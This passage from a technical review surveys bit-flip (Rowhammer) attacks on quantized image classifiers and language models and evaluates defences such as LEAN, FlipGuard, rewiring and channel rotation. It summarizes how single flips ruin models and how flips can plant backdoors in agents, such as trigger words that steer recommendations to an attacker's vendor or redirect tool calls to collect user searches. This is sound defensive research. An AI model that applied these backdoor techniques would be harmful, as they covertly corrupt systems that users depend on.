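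An INT8 ResNet-18 takes up about 11 megabytes. In a region of that size, the attacker could expect 0.2 flips at the 2025 rate and about 1,200 at the 2026 rate. The latter is far more than any flip count in the main comparison, but the attacker does not choose which bits flip. Only about one in 800 would be the sign bit of a weight in the sensitive tail, so a model placed at random in memory would have one or two seriously harmful flips.

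To do better, the attacker has to control where the model sits in memory. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this on real hardware in *ROBBIN*. They hammer a memory module in advance and record which cells flip, and in which direction. They then steer chosen parts of the model onto memory pages (blocks of 4,096 bytes) where the flips will have the effect they want. Their aim is a backdoor that makes the network misclassify any image carrying a certain pattern.

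On three modules from different manufacturers, 7.1%, 36.7% and 60.9% of the pages had cells that would flip, but the attack had a success rate of about 90% on all three. It flipped between 70 and 86 bits in an INT8 ResNet-20 and between 201 and 434 in an INT8 VGG-16, so attackers who can flip more than 20 bits are also worth preparing for.

Most of the difficulty is in flipping particular bits. Roy and colleagues cite an estimate that only 0.05% of memory cells, or one in 2,000, are vulnerable. If vulnerable cells are spread independently, an attacker must search about 2,000 pages to find one where a specific bit can be flipped, and about 4 million pages, or 16 gigabytes of memory, to find one where two specific bits can. The search takes longer if the bits must also flip in a particular direction.

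The other difficulty is that hammering a page flips all its vulnerable cells, not only the useful one. Roy and colleagues repeated an earlier attack that plans one flip per page, and hammering 112 pages of a VGG-16 produced 3,409 flips. Flip counts from progressive bit search leave out these unwanted flips. They can expose an attack that has to stay hidden, but they don't hinder an attacker who only wants to ruin the network. Training a network to tolerate random errors could even help a stealthy attacker, because the unwanted flips would then be less likely to reveal the attack. Roy and colleagues did not test their attack on robustly trained networks.

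Two networks with the same flip count can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to attack with Rowhammer. Thirty flips spread over 30 pages may be feasible, while five specific flips in one page are almost impossible on most modules. The last layer of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 has 5,120 weights and fills little more than one page, so a targeted attack that concentrates its flips there is harder to carry out than one would expect from its low flip count. A realistic test would limit the search to flips that a profiled memory module can produce, including the unwanted ones. Rahaman and Bhunia let the search flip any bit outside the code, which gives their attacker a freer choice of bits than a real one has.

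The attacker has even less choice when the memory's error correction is switched on. Across four graphics cards, Lin and colleagues found 387 places where two bits flipped within the same 16 bytes and only two where three did. The hardware corrects single flips and detects double flips, so lasting, undetected damage to the weights would come mainly from the rare triple flips, whose positions the attacker can't choose.

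## Why single bits matter so much in language models

Language models often have billions of weights, compared with about 138 million in the largest image classifier in the tests so far, yet a few bit flips can ruin them. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) ran progressive bit search on eight language models with 125 million to 14 billion weights and ruined each one with 2 to 18 flips. Other researchers have ruined language models with a single flip.

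Liu and Chen trace the worst failures to activation outliers, the few internal channels with far larger values than the rest. Flipping a bit in a weight that multiplies one of these values causes a large error. Attackers also have more possible goals with a language model than with a classifier, and they can target stored values that most defences ignore.

### How a language model uses its weights

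A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token from the earlier ones. Most current models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers, one per channel. OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, has 768 channels, and Llama-2-7B has 4,096.

The list passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both parts add their results to the list, and the sum is the next block's input. Most of the weights are in linear layers, which multiply their inputs by weights and add up the products.

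Researchers often measure damage to a language model by its perplexity. A perplexity of 100 means that the model's prediction of the next token is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely tokens. On Liu and Chen's test text, the undamaged OPT-125M and Llama-2-7B had perplexities of 25 and 5, respectively.

### How few flips are enough

Liu and Chen attacked INT8 weights and counted a model as broken once its perplexity exceeded 100. That is severe damage but still far from random guessing, which would give Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 32,000, the size of its vocabulary. Their flip counts are therefore not directly comparable with the 13 flips that reduced a ResNet-18 to chance level.

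Other studies measured accuracy instead. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) report in *SBFA* that an attack called AttentionBreaker needed three flips to cut the accuracy of an INT8 Llama-3-8B to 0% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Their own attack usually needed only one flip to push accuracy below chance level, which is 25% on MMLU and 50% on SST-2, a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative. They tested it on both benchmarks, using seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights.

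| Attack | Models | Bits the attacker could flip | Attack succeeded when | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive bit search, Liu and Chen | Eight, 125 million to 14 billion weights | INT8 linear weights | Perplexity exceeded 100 | 2 to 18 |
| AttentionBreaker | Llama-3-8B | INT8 weights | MMLU accuracy reached 0% | 3 |
| Guo and colleagues | Seven, 1.7 to 14 billion weights | All weights, in 16-bit floating point (BF16) | Accuracy fell below chance | 1 in all 14 tests |
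| Guo and colleagues | The same seven | INT8 weights only | Accuracy fell below chance | 1 in 11 of 14 tests |
| Guo and colleagues | The same seven | INT8 weights and the values left in floating point | Accuracy fell below chance | 1 in all 14 tests |

Guo and colleagues measured accuracy on only 100 examples and reported the best of three runs, but the effects are too large for these limitations to matter much. In most tests, accuracy fell to 0%, far below what guessing would give. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so the damaged models had probably stopped giving valid answers.

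Their attack also kept every changed weight within the normal range of its layer. The failures in floating-point models therefore did not come from the very large values that exponent flips can produce, and a check for out-of-range weights would not have caught the changed weights.

Larger models were not consistently safer. On MMLU, with weights in BF16, Guo and colleagues found 15 bits in Qwen3-4B and 40 in Qwen3-14B that could each ruin the model if flipped. The true numbers may be higher, because the attack tested only the 100 most promising candidates at a time. On one GPU, finding a ruinous bit took about 12 minutes for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 18 minutes for one with 14 billion.

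Bit flips chosen to lower MMLU accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B also reduced both models' accuracy to 0% on SST-2 and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Guo and colleagues reduced Qwen-1.8B's score to 0% with one bit flip. In an earlier experiment by Almalky and colleagues, the same model still scored 94% on SST-2 after 500 flips, which suggested that language models tolerate bit flips well. That attack flipped only the sign bits of floating-point weights, which changes a weight by just twice its magnitude, so the apparent robustness came from the restriction on the attack.

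Progressive bit search can also make a language model look safer than it is. The search needed at least two flips on every model Liu and Chen tested, but they separately found single bits that ruin three of those models.

### How an outlier multiplies the error

If a bit flip changes a weight by ΔW, and the weight multiplies an input x, the output of the linear layer changes by

Δy = x · ΔW.

In Liu and Chen's models, all the weights that feed the same output share one scale, so flipping the sign bit of any one of these weights changes it by the same magnitude. The size of the resulting error in that output therefore depends only on the input x.

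In one feed-forward layer of OPT-125M, the input from channel 706 reaches about 6, while the surrounding channels mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. In the earlier INT8 example, flipping the sign bit changed a weight by 0.504. The same flip in a weight that multiplies channel 706 would change the output by up to 6 × 0.504, or about 3.0. In a weight that multiplies a neighbouring channel, it would usually change the output by at most 0.2 × 0.504, or about 0.1, so the outlier can make the error about 30 times as large.

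Many small errors do not easily add up to one this big, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent, their squares add up, so it takes about 30², or 900, flips in ordinary channels to match one flip in channel 706. That is more than the 768 weights in each output of this layer.

The error then spreads through the model:

1. For each token, the flip changes one output of the layer by x · ΔW. Outlier channels tend to be large for many tokens, so the error can affect much of the text.
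2. The next linear layer multiplies the wrong output by a whole set of weights, which spreads the error over many channels.
3. The block adds the result to the token's list of numbers.
4. Every later block reads the damaged list, and attention can carry the error from one token to the tokens that follow it.

The equation covers only the first step. It does not predict how much the later blocks will amplify or dampen the error, so Liu and Chen also checked real failures. They verified one ruinous sign bit in each of three INT8 models and ranked the input channels of the affected layer by their largest value:

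| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after one flip | Rank of the channel | Largest value in the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 25.17 | 2,480 | 2nd of 768 | 7.81 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.18 | 21,800 | 1st of 4,096 | 9.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.13 | 428,000 | 1st of 3,584 | 141 |

The flip in Qwen2.5-7B left the model worse than random guessing, which would give a perplexity of about 150,000. The damaged model was assigning high probability to the wrong tokens.

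All three flips hit weights fed by one of the two largest channels in the layer. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but three cases are too few to show that every ruinous bit works this way. Guo and colleagues found that the ruinous bits in Llama-3.1-8B were concentrated in a single feed-forward layer near the start of the model, but they did not check whether outliers fed those weights. When they excluded that layer from the attack, they still found 18 ruinous bits elsewhere, mostly in the corresponding layer of the block before it.

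Outliers also limit how much a narrower weight range can help, because narrowing the range shrinks ΔW but leaves x unchanged. With the flip step halved, as LEAN achieved in a ResNet-18, a flip in channel 706 of OPT-125M would still have about 15 times the effect of an ordinary flip in the unprotected model.

### Random errors are usually harmless but occasionally ruinous

Liu and Chen found the weak spot in OPT-125M by testing random errors. In 500 trials, they flipped each bit of the INT8 linear weights with a probability of 0.03%, or about 200,000 flips per trial. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst.

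Liu and Chen then narrowed down which flips were responsible for some of the failed trials and tested those flips one at a time. Some of them could ruin the model on their own. Liu and Chen call such a bit a single point of failure.

The redundancy of a large model therefore protects it against most bit flips, but not all. OPT-125M usually tolerated 200,000 scattered errors because most were small and partly cancelled out, but it failed when one flip hit a weight whose error the rest of the network could not compensate for.

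If every failure came from a single bit, a failure rate of 5.2% would imply roughly 180 ruinous bits among the model's 680 million linear weight bits, or about one in 4 million. Channel 706 alone feeds 3,072 weights in the affected layer, so by this estimate most of those weights cannot have a ruinous bit. An outlier makes a weight more dangerous, but the damage must also depend on which output the weight feeds.

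Liu and Chen repeated the test on four larger models, with 1,000 trials each at the same bit error rate:

| Model | Average flips per trial | Trials with perplexity above 100 | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 859,000 | 2 | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 | 32,500 |

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B are about the same size and received almost the same number of flips, but Qwen failed 34 times and Llama once. The outlier behind Qwen's verified failure was about 15 times as large as Llama's, which may explain part of the difference. But OPT-125M had the smallest outlier of the three and failed most often. One reason may be that its normal perplexity was already closer to 100.

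Failures this rare are easy to miss in testing. With a failure rate of 5.2%, an engineer who tries ten random error patterns has a 59% chance of seeing no failure. Researchers who test classifiers usually report the average accuracy over many error patterns, but for a language model, the share of failed trials and the worst result are more informative.

### Goals other than lower accuracy

Users will soon notice if a language model produces nonsense. An attacker may therefore prefer a model that seems to work but gives false answers, helps with harmful requests or takes the wrong actions.

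In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) report the effects of flipping single bits in Qwen and DeepSeek models stored as .gguf files, a common format for running models on personal computers. Depending on the bit, the damaged models made factual errors, reasoned less well or produced harmful content. One answered an ordinary question by saying that humans should be exterminated.

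This evidence is weak because Yan and colleagues do not clearly state the number format or how many bits they flipped in each run. The models that produced harmful content also had an average accuracy of only 5.2%, compared with 57.3% after random flips. They were so badly damaged that a simple accuracy check would have revealed the attack.

The evidence is better for attacks on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps and use outside tools. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents*, flipped bits in six models with 8-bit weights that were acting as shopping assistants. The attack was meant to make the agent recommend the attacker's chosen vendor whenever a request contained a certain word. For example, a request for "sneakers" would always lead to Adidas.

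The attack succeeded in 92.6% to 99.2% of cases, depending on the model, while accuracy on requests without the trigger word was between 90% and 100%. Someone who tested the damaged agent only on such requests would probably have noticed little.

Wang and colleagues also describe an attack that changes which tool the agent uses but leaves its final answer the same. A shopping agent could send its searches to one platform instead of another and still recommend the same product. The attacker could then collect data on what people search for, and checking the agent's answers would not reveal the attack.

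Defences designed for classifiers may miss the bits such attacks use. A bit that matters only when a trigger word appears can rank low in estimates of average damage such as LEAN's, as the bits behind a single ImageNet class did.

### Stored values outside the linear layers

The values that a quantized language model stores in wider formats can be easier targets than its INT8 weights. When Guo and colleagues attacked only the INT8 weights of Gemma3-12B, no single flip they tried brought MMLU accuracy below chance. When they also attacked the values stored in BF16, such as normalization weights, they found 22 bits that could each bring accuracy below chance when flipped alone.

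**Scales.** In Liu and Chen's models, each scale is a 32-bit floating-point number that multiplies all the weights feeding one output. In an attention layer of Llama-2-7B, one scale covers 4,096 weights. Flipping the lowest bit of its exponent would double or halve all of those weights. The Flip-S attack, originally designed for image transformers, targets scales. In the shopping test, Wang and colleagues found that it produced the attacker's chosen result in 61% to 89% of cases, though in one model it lowered accuracy on other requests to 20%.

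Each normalization weight multiplies one channel for every token, so a single wrong value can affect all the text the model processes. The blind attack of Abumandour and colleagues relied on these weights.

The embedding table stores the initial list of numbers for each token. A flip there directly changes only one token's list, so a test on text without that token would miss it. Liu and Chen cite TrojBits, an attack that flips bits in this table.

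Liu and Chen excluded all three kinds of values from their tests. Their counts of 2 to 18 flips therefore apply only to attacks on the linear weights, and an attacker who can flip any bit in the model may need fewer.

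## Trained robustness tested on transformers and language models

Researchers have tested most trained defences only on image classifiers. Often, the closest they came to a language model was a small image transformer. Pranto and colleagues found that such a transformer gained about as much from Hessian-aware training as ordinary classifiers did. Few studies have tested trained defences on language models directly. Rahaman and Bhunia applied LEAN to three small language models, and Chen, Tan and colleagues trained five models on random errors in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* (2025). *BitHydra* (2025), which describes a new attack, includes a brief test of ordinary fine-tuning.

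With LEAN alone, all three models still failed within ten chosen bit flips. When an error-correcting code also covered 1% of the weights, LEAN clearly helped one of them. A defence that mixes a model's internal channels and needs no training kept six of eight models working through 100 flips without an error-correcting code.

### LEAN on three language models

Rahaman and Bhunia fine-tuned the linear layers of Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-1.5B for one epoch on a million tokens of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned a control version of each model in the same way, but without LEAN's penalties on gradients and weight range. The cut-off for the sensitive tail is the threshold for the control's top 1%.

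| Model | λ | Weights above the cut-off | Reduction | Perplexity, control | Perplexity, LEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 10 | 0.58% | 1.7× | 13.86 | 14.51 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3 | 0.43% | 2.3× | 11.47 | 12.09 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 0.19% | 5.3× | 11.47 | 13.96 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 3 | 0.29% | 3.4× | 10.78 | 12.90 |

The tail shrank by a factor of 1.7 to 5.3, compared with 5 to 13 in the classifiers, and performance suffered more. Perplexity rose by about 5% in the first two rows and by about 20% in the others. These increases may understate the harm, because Rahaman and Bhunia fine-tuned and tested on the same kind of text. A model could get worse at arithmetic or conversation without its perplexity on Wikipedia articles changing much.

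The right penalty strength, λ, also differed between models. A value of 3 suited Llama-3.2-1B but was too strong for Qwen2-1.5B. Rahaman and Bhunia attribute this to the penalty being summed over the weights, so that a larger model needs a smaller λ. But their printed formula averages over the weights, so their explanation offers little guidance for choosing λ in a model with 7 billion weights.

A second measurement suggests that the range penalty worked as intended on the two smaller models. When Rahaman and Bhunia rounded the weights to 4 bits, LEAN (λ = 3) lowered the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B from 21.4 to 18.9 and that of Qwen2-0.5B from 21.1 to 19.3. Outlying weights make the rounding steps coarser, so a model with fewer of them loses less precision in rounding. The perplexity of Qwen2-1.5B was higher with LEAN, at 14.4 compared with 13.3 without it.

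### The same models under attack

Rahaman and Bhunia then ran a progressive search that flipped only sign bits in the INT8 versions. Without a code, all six models, trained with LEAN or not, had a perplexity above a million after ten flips. The table shows the results with a code covering the top 1% of weights in each model's own ranking. "Destroyed" again means a perplexity above a million.

| Model | No flips | 10 flips | 20 flips | 50 flips | 100 flips |
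|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, control | 12.2 | 12.5 | 14.4 | 122 | 210 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, LEAN (λ = 3) | 12.6 | 20.8 | 28.5 | 41.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2-0.5B, control | 14.3 | 29.5 | destroyed | destroyed | destroyed |
| Qwen2-0.5B, LEAN (λ = 10) | 14.7 | 15.0 | 115 | destroyed | destroyed |
| Qwen2-1.5B, control | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.2 | destroyed | destroyed |
| Qwen2-1.5B, LEAN (λ = 3) | 13.0 | 13.1 | 16.3 | destroyed | destroyed |

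LEAN's best result is on Llama-3.2-1B. Liu and Chen count a model as broken at a perplexity of 100. The control reached that threshold between 20 and 50 flips, while the LEAN version stayed below it through all 100. But the LEAN version was worse than the control for the first 20 flips, and after all 100 its perplexity was five times its starting value. An operator who expects an attacker to manage only 10 or 20 flips would be better off with the code alone.

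LEAN made Qwen2-0.5B slightly more robust to bit flips but did not help Qwen2-1.5B. The smaller model stayed near normal for ten flips, by which point the control's perplexity had doubled. Rahaman and Bhunia call the LEAN version still usable after 20 flips, but its perplexity was then 115, which is high for a usable model.

Rahaman and Bhunia do not explain the early disadvantage on Llama. Gradient masking may be the cause, since it can leave harmful weights outside the code, and they checked for it only on a ResNet-18. The disadvantage could also be due to chance, since each row comes from one training run and one attack. They describe the language-model results as preliminary.

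Model size helps explain why LEAN alone achieved so little. Llama-3.2-1B has about 970 million weights in its linear layers, so a tail of 0.43% still contains about 4 million, and an attacker needs fewer than ten of these. The ResNet-18 had 13,000 weights in its tail after LEAN.

### Fine-tuning on random errors

FlipGuard, the defence of Chen and colleagues, resembles random bit error training. At each step the computer picks a random share of the weights, flips one random bit in each, and compares the outputs of the damaged and undamaged models. Training minimizes

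L(w) + λ · ‖f(w̃) − f(w)‖₂,

where f(w) is the model's output with clean weights and f(w̃) its output with damaged ones. The second term teaches the damaged model to agree with the clean one, whereas random bit error training asks it for the right answer.

FlipGuard also protects the top exponent bit of floating-point weights. Training keeps every weight's magnitude below 2, so this bit is always 0, and the computer resets it to 0 when the model runs. The restriction has little effect on the model, because only 1,445 of GPT-2's 124 million weights exceeded this limit.

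Chen and colleagues tested the models with errors in 1% of the stored values:

| Model and test | No errors | Errors, undefended | Errors, FlipGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 accuracy | 93.18% | 76.12% | 85.39% |
| GPT-2, WikiText-103 perplexity | 40.45 | 92.64 | 56.29 |
| OpenLlama-3B, WikiText-103 perplexity | 22.89 | 55.94 | 40.62 |
| Gemma 2-2B, WikiText-103 perplexity | 23.45 | 60.64 | 48.29 |
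| Llama 3.2-1B, GSM8K accuracy | 44.41% | 32.35% | 38.84% |

FlipGuard did better than five rival defences in 15 of 18 comparisons, but this count does not show how much training contributed. For GPT-2 on SST-2, with errors in 1% of the values, training alone raised accuracy from 75.61% to 77.32%, protecting the exponent bit raised it to 78.34%, and the two together raised it to 80.58%. The gain from training alone is about as large as the spread that Chen and colleagues report for such scores. At an error rate of 10%, training alone made a much clearer difference, raising accuracy from 60.81% to 70.97%.

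The scores without the defense are hard to reconcile with the errors that Chen and colleagues describe. If the weights were 32-bit floating-point numbers, as in their analysis, flipping one random bit in 1% of GPT-2's weights would flip the top exponent bit about 39,000 times. A single such flip made a ResNet-18 malfunction, yet GPT-2 still classified three quarters of the sentences correctly. The simulation may have limited the damage, so the gains are weak evidence of protection against real memory errors.

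The same experiments include one of the few tests of an older defence on language models. Chen and colleagues applied the 2020 method of He and colleagues, which they describe as combining binarization-aware training and clustering. It helped in 12 of the 18 comparisons and did harm in the other six. For BERT on SST-2, accuracy with errors was 70.19% with this defence and 76.12% without any. Chen and colleagues do not give the defended model's accuracy without errors, so the drop could be the accuracy normally lost when weights are made coarser.

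Chen and colleagues combined FlipGuard with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small extra matrices called adapters. Training GPT-2 on SST-2 this way took only 22% longer than standard fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues did not test any model against flips chosen by an attacker. Such a test would be worth running because random bit error training protected a classifier against chosen flips.

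A code can do far better against random errors alone. *SANAI* (2026) describes a code that stores its check bits inside the weights of an INT8 language model, so it takes no extra memory. With 40% of the weights covered, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B kept the same perplexity to two decimal places at a bit error rate of 8%. The two smallest models tested deteriorated sharply at that rate.

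### Ordinary fine-tuning and clipping

The attack in *BitHydra* makes a language model keep writing until it reaches its length limit, which wastes the operator's computing time. It flips one to four bits in the weights that score the end-of-text token, the signal that an answer is finished. The paper tests two simple defences. One is ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on a set of instructions, meant to move the critical bits. The other clips each layer's weights to their original range while the model runs. The table gives the share of answers that reached the limit of 2,048 tokens:

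| Model | No defence | Fine-tuning | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 100% | 94% | 98% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 81% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 99% | 94% | 79% |

Neither fine-tuning nor clipping offers much protection, but the test is weak evidence about training for robustness. The fine-tuning used no penalty and no injected errors. The clipping limited weights to the range they already had, and a flipped INT8 weight can hardly leave that range because the largest weight sets the scale. In the classifier experiments, clipping worked by narrowing the range during training.

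The attack points to a likely weakness of LEAN, which failed to protect last-layer weights specific to one class on ImageNet. A language model's last layer has a set of weights for each of tens of thousands of tokens. The end-of-text token appears only once per answer, so LEAN would probably rank its weights low, though nobody has tested this.

### Why the gains are hard to transfer

LEAN gained most from narrowing the weight range in classifiers, but a narrower range does not change the activation outliers involved in the worst bit flips in a language model.

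LEAN's other penalty could in principle affect weights that take an outlier as input, since these tend to have large gradients. To lower such a gradient, training has to shrink the outlier or make later layers respond less to the output. Either may change what the model computes, and the worse perplexity in the stronger LEAN runs is consistent with this.

Training time and memory are further obstacles. LEAN takes about 1.5 times as long as plain fine-tuning of every weight, which is already demanding. For a model with 7 billion weights in 32-bit precision, the weights take 28 gigabytes and their gradients another 28, and the second backward pass needs additional memory. Liu and Chen cite the extra optimization and possible harm to the undamaged model as reasons to avoid retraining altogether.

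Adapters would reduce the memory needed, but they work poorly with range penalties. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a typical adapter might have 65,000 trainable parameters for 16.8 million weights. It can shift the matrix in only a few directions, so it cannot shrink thousands of scattered outliers individually. Training on injected errors suits adapters better because it needs only the model's outputs.

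LEAN also needs training data, and the developers of many downloadable models do not publish theirs. A user can substitute other text, as Rahaman and Bhunia did with Wikipedia articles. If the model was trained to follow instructions, training on the substitute text risks weakening that ability, and perplexity on that text would not reveal the loss.

Even a successful penalty on the linear weights would leave other stored values unprotected. Most defences protect only the weights, according to *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, which describes a blind attack that targets values stored in wider formats and can use any flip there. FlipGuard is an exception. When Chen and colleagues put errors only in GPT-2's embedding table, the defence raised the model's MMLU accuracy from 29.10% to 37.25%, compared with 45.17% without errors. For errors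 in the normalization weights, the gain was only 0.4 points, but those errors did little harm even without the defence.

In *BitFlipScope*, Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) repair a damaged model instead of training it to resist bit flips. They locate the damaged block by scaling its contribution up and down and measuring the loss, then reduce that contribution without fine-tuning. They note that most methods for detecting and recovering from faults were designed for smaller networks.

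### Rewiring the connections

A trained defence would have to match two defences that change a finished model without training it. The first, from *Forget and Rewire* (Nazari, Makrani and colleagues, 2024), finds inputs that are almost always close to zero and uses their weights as spare copies of important weights.

Suppose a layer computes x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃, where w₁ is important and x₂ is nearly always zero. The method overwrites w₂ with w₁ and sends half of x₁ to each copy:

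(x₁/2)·w₁ + (x₁/2)·w₁ + x₃w₃.

The output hardly changes. But if x₁ is an outlier of 6, the error from a flip in either copy is now multiplied by 3 instead of 6, so it changes the output half as much. The gradient of each copy also halves, so the attacker's search may pick a less important weight instead.

Nazari and colleagues tested this defence on image transformers and on BERT-large, a text model with 334 million weights. An attacker needed 1.6 to 4 times as many bit flips to lower accuracy by more than 10%. The increase was smallest when the attacker knew how they had rewired the model. The defence lowered ImageNet accuracy by just under 2 points. It increased running time and storage by up to 4.5% and 9.3% when they hid 15% of the weights in each layer.

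Forget-and-Rewire helped only a little on the eight language models that Liu and Chen attacked with progressive bit search. Without the defense, the models failed after 2 to 18 bit flips. The defense raised that number for six of them, but none lasted beyond 46 flips. Liu and Chen rewired only 0.05% of the connections to limit overhead, so rewiring more might have worked better.

The same light rewiring was enough to protect against random errors. In 1,000 trials on each of four models, no rewired model exceeded a perplexity of 100, while the undefended Qwen2.5-7B exceeded it 34 times.

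### Rotating the channels

Liu and Chen's own defence spreads each outlier over many channels. If X holds a layer's inputs, W its weights, and Q is a rotation, a matrix whose transpose Qᵀ undoes it, then

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW).

The engineer computes QᵀW once and stores it in place of W. While the model runs, the computer applies Q to the inputs. The output is the same as before, apart from rounding.

The basic step replaces the values a and b of two channels with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. If one channel holds an outlier of 6 and the other holds 0, both end up with a magnitude of about 4.2. In Llama-2-7B, repeating this step twelve times with new pairings spreads each channel's value over all 4,096 channels, and each receives 1/64 of the original magnitude. The outlier of 9.44 behind the verified failure in that model would then contribute about 0.15 to each channel, though contributions from other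 channels could make the total higher.

Full mixing of every channel is slow, so Liu and Chen mix the channels with the largest values most thoroughly. They compared their method with QuaRot, an existing rotation that its developers designed to improve 4-bit models. The flip counts cover eight models and the costs four:

| Defence | Flips until perplexity exceeds 100 | Extra time to process a prompt | Extra time per generated token |
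|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 18 | | |
| Forget-and-Rewire | At most 46 | 149% to 759% | 51% to 221% |
| QuaRot | 40 to more than 100 | 14% to 68% | 4% to 15% |
| Liu and Chen's rotation | 79 to more than 100 | 5.2% to 14.1% | 0.5% to 9.8% |

With Liu and Chen's rotation, OPT-125M reached the threshold after 79 flips and Qwen2.5-0.5B after 99. The other six models were still below it when the test ended at 100 flips. Qwen2.5-7B also stayed close to its normal accuracy on three sets of questions. The times for Forget-and-Rewire come from Liu and Chen's own implementation and are much longer than those Nazari and colleagues measured on smaller models, so a better implementation might reduce them.

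An experiment by Liu and Chen strongly supports the outlier explanation. They kept the amount of mixing the same but assigned it to channels at random, so some outliers received only light mixing. After 100 flips, the perplexity of Llama-2-7B was 181,000, compared with 5.31 when the largest channels received the most mixing. The protection therefore depends on spreading the outliers, and moderate mixing elsewhere does not replace it.

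Liu and Chen assumed an attacker who could flip bits in the INT8 linear weights but not in the embedding table, the normalization weights, the scales, or the data that the rotation stores. That data includes a list of the channel order, and a wrong entry could misplace a channel for every token. The rotation cannot cover the normalization weights either, because they scale each channel separately, and scaling before mixing gives a different result from scaling after it.

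The flip counts also come from a single search method, progressive bit search. The attacker computed gradients on the rotated weights, which is a fair test, but the method had already missed single bits that ruin undefended models when flipped, and it could miss some in rotated models too. In a separate test, Liu and Chen needed between 1,906 and 12,197 flips to recreate three known one-bit failures in the rotated models. They note that an attacker might find a different route that takes fewer flips.

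### Could training remove the outliers instead?

Rotation leaves the outliers in the model and spreads them out each time the model runs. Training could instead penalize large channel values until the model no longer produces them. This would not add to the running time and would leave no rotation data to attack. The penalty would also need no second derivatives, so it would take less computation than LEAN or Hessian-aware training.

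No trained defence described here does this, and the idea is untested against bit flips. The random-assignment experiment gives reason to expect some benefit, since it shows how much depends on the outliers, but it does not show that a model can learn to do without them while keeping perplexity acceptable.

Such a penalty could also fail in a familiar way, because training could satisfy it by shrinking an outlier channel and enlarging its weights. Suppose the channel has a value of 6 and its weight for one output is 0.05, while the largest weight for that output is 0.1. A sign-bit flip changes a weight by about 0.1, so a flip in the outlier's weight causes an error of about 0.6. Training could shrink the channel to 0.6 and raise its weight to 0.5, which leaves the output unchanged. A flip would then change a weight by about 0.5, so the error in the outlier's contribution would still be 0.3,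 and flips in all the other weights for that output would do five times as much damage. The penalty would therefore need to be combined with a range penalty.

A direct test would fine-tune the same model with and without both penalties, rotate a third copy, and attack all three with progressive bit search and the single-flip search of Guo and colleagues. The attacker should also be able to flip bits in the scales and normalization weights, because a model can shrink its outliers by moving their magnitude into those values.
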